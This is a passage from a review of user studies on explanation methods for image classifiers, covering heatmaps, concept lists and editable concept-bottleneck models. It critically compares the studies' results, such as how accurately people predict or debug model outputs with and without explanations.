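In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran ACE and CRAFT in a similar experiment and got very different results. Their own method ranks the features in the network's last layer by how much each adds to the predicted class's score, then adds features until they reproduce the prediction, which usually takes only one in a ResNet50. To find what each feature responds to, it blurs larger and larger parts of the image until the feature falls below a threshold, then draws boxes around the blurred parts.

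They recruited 531 people, of whom 465 passed the screening. The leaf images were no longer available, so otters and beavers replaced them. The three study phases had 5, 10 and 15 images. The first row of the table gives average accuracy, and the others give utility:

| | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, accuracy | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
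| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's utility on huskies was 0.89 in this study and 1.53 in the original. This shows that CRAFT's large advantage may depend on details of the experiment. It does not show that CRAFT misleads people, because the difference between CRAFT and no explanation was not significant. Geng and colleagues used new images and presented all the methods as boxes, which makes the displays comparable but may have removed what made CRAFT useful. They were also testing a competitor to their own method.

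VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation only on huskies. On otters and beavers, people without explanations were already so accurate that no method could have scored above 1.12. The fox task also seems to have been much easier than the original one, since people without explanations got 85.7% right, compared with 59.9% on the original. The network may have made fewer mistakes on the new images, which would make the task a weaker test of whether people can understand failures.

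None of the groups saw heatmaps of the network's decisions, so this study cannot show whether concepts work better than heatmaps. VisionLogic's boxes, like heatmaps, mark regions without naming what they contain, so its success on huskies could come from marking the background accurately.

### How many concepts people can use

CRAFT and VisionLogic show people pictures, while other methods list named concepts with weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people can use such lists. In one of their explanations, the score for "bedroom" is a weighted sum in which a bed adds 4.2, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, a sofa subtracts 1.3, and many other concepts have smaller effects.

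The experiment had 125 online workers in four groups. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten images, workers in these groups marked which concepts were present, and the software added up the weights for four kinds of scene. The workers then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
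|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts in the image that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. People predicted the classifier's output only slightly more accurately with concepts than with example images, and they took longer. Accuracy varied so widely between individuals that the small difference means little.

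For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction. They used only images for which marking every concept correctly would give the network's answer. Every wrong prediction therefore came from misjudged concepts, for instance when someone overlooked the bed and "bedroom" lost 4.2 points. Because the software did the arithmetic, the experiment mainly measured how well people recognise concepts and, to a much lesser extent, whether they understood the network's rule.

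In a second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each matched the network's predictions. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using no more than 32 concepts.

This limit is based on people's preferences and on the decline in recognition. Predictions were about equally accurate with 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody had to work with 64. The participants also had little experience with machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers debugging a model might accept a longer list if it described the model more accurately. But 32 is far below the thousands of concepts that can affect one prediction in some bottleneck models.

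### Ideal heatmaps

Heatmaps may fail to help because the maps are poor or because people have trouble using even good ones. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) separated these possibilities by using artificial maps designed to be as helpful as possible. The researchers gave two tasks to each of 43 people with some machine learning experience.

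The first task involved two networks for detecting buses and trains, one trained on correct labels and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as containing a bus or train. For each of 12 images, participants chose the network they thought was more likely to be right. In the second task, they predicted whether the correctly trained network would change its answer after part of the image was blurred. The blurred area was 60% as wide and 60% as high as the image.

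In the first task, the ideal maps highlighted a vehicle (if the image had one) when the network detected a bus or train, and something else when it did not. People could always find the answer by comparing the two maps. In the second task, the ideal maps gave only a strong hint. They highlighted the vehicle when blurring it might change the network's answer, and random specks when the network had found no bus or train, so blurring would change nothing.

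Some people saw maps only while studying 32 examples, and others also saw them during the test.

| Maps | Shown during | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Study | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Study and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Study | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Study and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
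| Ideal | Study | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Ideal | Study and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a significant difference once Im and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. But each row represents only about six people, and the averages are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. The ideal maps could have had a moderate benefit that the study was too small to detect.

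People chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time even when they saw the ideal maps. The maps contained the answer, but participants interpreted them in widely different ways, so a better saliency method would not by itself solve this problem.

Participants also described the networks in their own words, which is closer to naming a fault than predicting their outputs is. With the ideal maps, 41.7% mentioned that one network mistook cars or other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with 16.7% without maps. In the blur task, maps seemed to distract people from a simple pattern: the network never changed its answer if it had found no bus or train in the original image. Without maps, 83.3% noticed this, compared with 33.3% with the ideal maps and 12.5% with the real ones.

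These percentages come from only a handful of people, but they suggest that a prediction test can miss some of what people learn from an explanation. If the engineer learned from an explanation that her network uses the hospital tag, the explanation would be useful for debugging even if she predicted the network's grades no better than before.

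## Debugging sessions with practitioners and decisions made with concept models

An engineer debugging a vision model has to choose which images to open, guess what is wrong, check the guess and decide what to change. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine learning practitioners do this in one-hour sessions. Six had built an image model once or never, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

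### A bird classifier with planted bugs

Each participant took over a classifier for ten bird species from a fictional intern, who had collected the training pictures through a web search. The participant had to say whether a company could release it and, if not, what to improve. The researchers had selected the pictures so that the network would learn several faults, which they call bugs:

- Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did. Some test pictures of this species had no cactus.
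- The network recognised hooded mergansers, a species of duck, by the water around them. The test pictures had water too, so the network still got them right.
- The monk parakeet was the only green bird, so its colour alone was enough to identify it.
- The training pictures of pine grosbeaks showed the red males, so the network confused the yellow females with American goldfinches.

The interface included a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each species for each of the others. Clicking on a cell opened the pictures counted in it, along with SmoothGrad heatmaps. Participants could also see concepts in words, which came from crowd workers who had described what the heatmaps highlighted. The software counted these descriptions. If "cactus" described the highlighted area in 20 of 100 pictures, and the network classified 5 of those 20 correctly, the interface showed a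 frequency of 20% and an accuracy of 25%. A search page let people look up any concept, and another page listed the features that experts use to recognise each species.

These concepts come from heatmaps, not from the network's activations, so any error in a heatmap carries over to the statistics. A worker who writes "cactus" also cannot know whether the network responded to the plant's shape, colour or texture. Four participants raised doubts of this kind about the statistics, and only two asked how the software computed the heatmaps.

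Balayn and colleagues count two thirds of the practitioners as successful. A participant earned one point for describing a bug and proposing a suitable correction, or half a point for a good description alone. Participants averaged 3.5 bugs, and some experienced ones found as many as seven.

The average is hard to interpret for two reasons. Three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs because they did not want to debug by examining features, and the researchers left them out of the plots without saying whether the average includes them. After the free exploration, the researchers also discussed four specific failures with participants, so the scores partly reflect what people worked out after a prompt.

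Participants most needed prompting to find correct predictions made for bad reasons. They usually started from the mistakes in the confusion matrix and did not think to check correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. Some found such a bug by accident, because the page for a mistake also showed heatmaps of correctly classified birds. Others read the list of concepts for the whole dataset and wondered why "water" or "branch" was on it. For them, the list served the same purpose as a warning in the experiments with planted faults.

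### Pictures first, words second

All but one participant preferred heatmaps to concepts in words, because they could skim pictures faster than phrases. They used the words when a heatmap marked part of an unfamiliar bird and they could not tell which feature it indicated.

The concept statistics showed which features the network used often, such as red for pine grosbeaks, while the heatmaps and pictures were better for rare mistakes. For example, when the network mistook an American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak, participants saw that the photograph's brightness, which the statistics did not include, had made something in it look red. Many participants used one kind of explanation to form a suspicion and the other to check it.

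Only half of the participants used the search page. Three said searching works best for someone who already knows which features tend to cause trouble. One, who worked with medical images, would have searched X-rays for parts of a pacemaker. The search page, like TCAV, is therefore better for checking known risks than for finding unknown ones.

The explanations also led to wrong diagnoses. Some participants assumed that any feature a heatmap marked was good if the bird was classified correctly and bad if it was not. Others drew conclusions from very few pictures. One participant decided that the network relied too much on colour for most species, found pictures that seemed to confirm this, and did not investigate which colours and species caused problems.

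### What sessions without a control group can show

Nobody in this study debugged the classifier without explanations, so we cannot attribute the 3.5 bugs to the explanations. A careful person could notice from the pictures alone that cacti appear with only one species, and could learn from the page of expert knowledge that female grosbeaks are yellow. Balayn and colleagues note that participants suggested more precise corrections than people in earlier interviews, but those interviewees discussed a different, hypothetical classifier and had no working tool.

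The sessions are better evidence about how people work. Some practitioners found several faults within an hour using this interface. Participants with little experience who found one bug or none did not know where to start, and simple hints about how others had used the explanations helped people who were struggling. People also overlooked faults behind the model's right answers even though the interface could display them, which is informative even without a control group.

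A second paper, *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), suggests that this neglect is common. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners with at least three years of experience in industry or public organisations. They described a classifier that tells blind people what kind of room they are in, and asked how the participants would decide whether it was ready for use. They showed its accuracy, a confusion matrix and example pictures that hinted at shortcuts.

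Of the participants with moderate or high experience of image models, 75% did not bring up searching for hidden faults until prompted. Some did not know, or had forgotten, that a model can be right for a bad reason. Others did not mind, including one who said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore."

Saliency maps were almost the only explanations anyone mentioned using, and most participants used them to communicate about a model with other people, such as clients. Only three tested a suspicion directly, for example by hiding part of an image to see whether the prediction changed. The others usually made a correction, retrained the model and checked whether it improved.

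Several participants wanted something close to concept statistics, such as a count of the objects in all misclassified dining rooms. Yet when the researchers showed such statistics to experienced participants, only half could think of a use for them. Practice may have changed since 2023, but a tool that lists concepts will not help people who open it only after seeing a worrying accuracy figure.

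### Explanations that people can click on

The bird interface combined many functions, and some participants found it overwhelming at first. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared simpler displays in a study of 24 people with varying experience of machine learning and birds. Each person saw heatmaps, concepts and prototypes (regions of training images that resemble parts of the new image). A bar chart showed the importance of each concept, with absent concepts crossed out.

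Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones. The first had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation. In the second, pointing at a part of the bird displayed its name, or pointing at a concept marked its place in the picture. The third let people edit the bird, such as by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

The static concept chart confused 16 of the 24 participants. One did not understand what the crossed-out names meant until she changed the colour of a part and watched the bars move. Such edits helped six people interpret a static chart more accurately.

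Participants preferred the version that linked names and places over both the static and the editable versions. This fits the earlier result on huskies and wolves, where CRAFT's concepts worked best when paired with maps of their location. But preference is weaker evidence than performance, and participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with any version.

Twenty participants said that editing helped them understand the model's reasoning, while 12 found it overwhelming. Six parts with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and changing several parts at once made it hard to tell which one had caused an effect. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and reset it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that software enforce this procedure.

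The researchers made mock-ups of the explanations by hand. Participants had about two minutes with each to name the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation. They did not have to find a fault, so the study can guide the design of a debugging tool but cannot show that the tool would work.

### Deciding case by case with a bottleneck

The participants in the remaining studies were users, not developers. They classified individual cases with help from a concept bottleneck model but didn't have to accept its prediction. If they could edit its concepts, they could carry out the interventions that earlier experiments had only simulated with the dataset's labels.

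Bogani and colleagues ran such a study with 342 people, using the model for Savannah and Le Conte's sparrows. They divided participants into four groups. One worked alone, one saw only the model's label, one also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and one could switch these concepts on and off and watch the label change. Everyone classified ten photographs without feedback. The model was wrong on two of them.

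| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate values are calculated from the other figures. For people who worked alone, accuracy on the two photographs the model got wrong is (73 − 0.8 × 74) / 0.2 = 69%. Rounding makes these values uncertain by about four points in either direction.

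Both groups with concepts did significantly better than people who worked alone, while the group with only the label did not. But the differences among the three groups with help were not significant. The model's accuracy on these photographs was 80%, so people with concepts were only slightly more accurate than the model.

The last column, which covers photographs the model got wrong, matters most for debugging. All three groups with help appear to have done worse on these photographs than unaided people. None of the differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the one between no help and fixed concepts comes close (p = 0.058). Each person saw only two such photographs, which makes moderate effects hard to detect. Still, these figures provide no evidence that seeing the concepts without being able to edit them helped people catch errors. The higher overall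 accuracy with concepts came from photographs the model got right.

Bogani and colleagues set up conditions that favoured the concepts. They used only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible. They also chose six concepts whose labels differ between the two species, so someone who set all six to the dataset's values would always get the right species.

The displayed names did not always match what the encoder had learned, because the researchers had reworded some of them to make them easier to understand. The encoder had learned "buff nape" and "brown crown" from the bird dataset's labels, but people saw "warm-coloured eyebrow" and "crested head". The nape is the back of the neck, and a crown can be brown without having a crest. When a participant switched off "crested head", she and the encoder may both have been right, since the bird could have had a brown crown and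 no crest.

The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had worked alone and only nine were in the group with editable concepts. If people failed because they were careless, those left in the group that worked alone were unusually careful, and the study would understate the benefit of the model. The researchers stopped assigning people to groups at random after the first 400, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

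### Who edits the concepts

People who could edit concepts mostly did so as intended. They changed 5% of the correct values, but only 33% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 88% on photographs where they changed at least one concept and 79% on the others.

Thirty of the 86 people in this group (35%) never changed anything. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, which is significantly higher than the 79% with the label only (p = 0.049). Its accuracy on photographs that the model got wrong rises from 60% to 65%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that active interaction is important for these models to be useful.

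This comparison has a self-selection problem. People who bother to edit concepts may also look more closely at the birds, in which case they would have done better with any kind of help. The group that saw only the label surely had careless members too, but they had no concepts to edit, so the researchers could not identify and remove them in the same way.

In a second study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% with the model's label, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. On emails that the model got wrong, fixed concepts improved accuracy over the label alone (68% against 55%), while editing concepts brought no significant gain.

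Bogani and colleagues argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result for birds, because removing the people who never edited did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. The figures in their supplement make this argument look weaker. For emails, removing these people raised the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people. For birds, it raised them from 1.98 to 2.69 times. Since the email results also improved, though by less, self-selection could account for a good part of the gain on birds. A better test would require some users to check every concept and compare all of them with a group that cannot edit.

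Visible errors in the concepts may also affect whether people accept the label. In an exploratory analysis of correctly classified photographs, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject the right label more often when more of the displayed concepts were wrong. People who could edit them did not show this tendency, and the difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042). Rejecting a right label is a mistake when identifying a bird, but the same distrust would be a good start for debugging, because a wrong concept alongside a right label is a sign of a problem.

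### Card players and dermatologists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested editable concepts on two tasks. In the first, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that took images of the cards as input. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. In the second, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten.

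The card players formed eight groups of 13. Half the groups used an accurate model and half a weaker one, and the groups saw different amounts of explanation. Players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction). The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. Players who edited concepts were not significantly more accurate than the others.

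Players who edited concepts agreed with the model more often, which Furby and colleagues interpret as greater trust. Overall agreement was 86.7% for moves with an edit and 77.1% for moves without one. But this measure counts any move that matches one of the model's suggestions, whether before or after an edit. Agreement with the first suggestion was nearly the same, at 76.7% and 77.1%. Players could also adjust the concepts until the model recommended the move they already had in mind. Panigrahi and colleagues warn of the same risk with edited bird examples.

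The dermatologists agreed with the model's original prediction on 81.8% of the photographs for which they left the concepts unchanged, and on 65.6% of those for which they edited them. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts who do not edit trust the model too much. But the dermatologists may have edited concepts because they already doubted the prediction.

Half of the dermatologists also saw saliency maps. These six were right on 81.7% of the photographs and the other six on 75.0%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09, again one-tailed). The six with maps made 11 edits, while the others made 82. The maps may have given them some of the information that the others sought by editing, though a few very active people could also explain the gap.

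Every dermatologist had access to concepts and could edit them, so the study cannot show whether either feature improved their diagnoses. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the interface for making people set yes-or-no concepts with a slider. A value of 0.6 for "the dealer has multiple cards" has no obvious meaning to a player.

In the skin study, the experts' edits generally kept the concept values as accurate as before or improved them, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not become more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the diagnosis. In the simulations of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, correcting the knee concepts quickly reduced the error. Real experts make fewer corrections, and they may choose concepts that matter to a doctor but have little weight in the model. In the card game, however, edits kept or raised the accuracy of the weaker model, which misread more cards.

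As in the sparrow study, many people never used the concept-editing controls, including 29 of the 52 card players who had them and five of the 12 dermatologists.

### One wrong answer and a faulty model

In the 2023 interviews, Balayn and colleagues distinguish a failure, which is observable wrong behaviour, from a bug, which is its cause. The users in the sparrow study dealt with failures. When a user switches "striped chest" on, this corrects the label for that photograph but doesn't change the encoder, which may miss the stripes on the next bird for the same reason. The user can correct that label too without knowing why the encoder missed them.

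Finding the cause requires comparing many images. Suppose the engineer's network grades 1,000 knees, 100 of which have the hospital tag. It is wrong on 10 of the tagged knees and on 18 of the 900 others. A radiologist who checks every X-ray could correct all 28 grades without noticing anything unusual, because most of the misgraded X-rays have no tag. The fault appears only when someone sorts the X-rays by tag and finds an error rate of 10% with the tag and 2% without it.

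Catching every error would still leave out the 90 tagged knees that the network graded correctly. The network may have graded some of these correctly only because of the tag, but a doctor deciding on treatment would not object to a correct grade. The practitioners in both of Balayn's studies tended to overlook correct predictions that may have been made for the wrong reasons, and people have no reason to look for them when a task rewards only correct labels.

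The weaker model in the card game had a systematic fault, because it had trained on aces and sevens with a different design from those in the game. Players made about two edits per move throughout the study when it misread concepts, so they noticed at least some of the individual errors. This would have been a good test of whether players could spot a systematic fault, but the researchers did not ask whether they had realised which cards caused the errors.

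Edits from many users could connect the two tasks, because an engineer could collect them and look for concepts that users change unusually often. None of these studies tried this. If a fifth of the concept values in the sparrow study were wrong, 1,000 values would include 200 wrong ones. At the observed rates, users would change 66 of these and 40 of the 800 correct ones, so about 62% of all edits would be to wrong values. For the knee network, the engineer might find that radiologists often lower "bone spur", but would still have to put those X-rays side by side and notice the tag.
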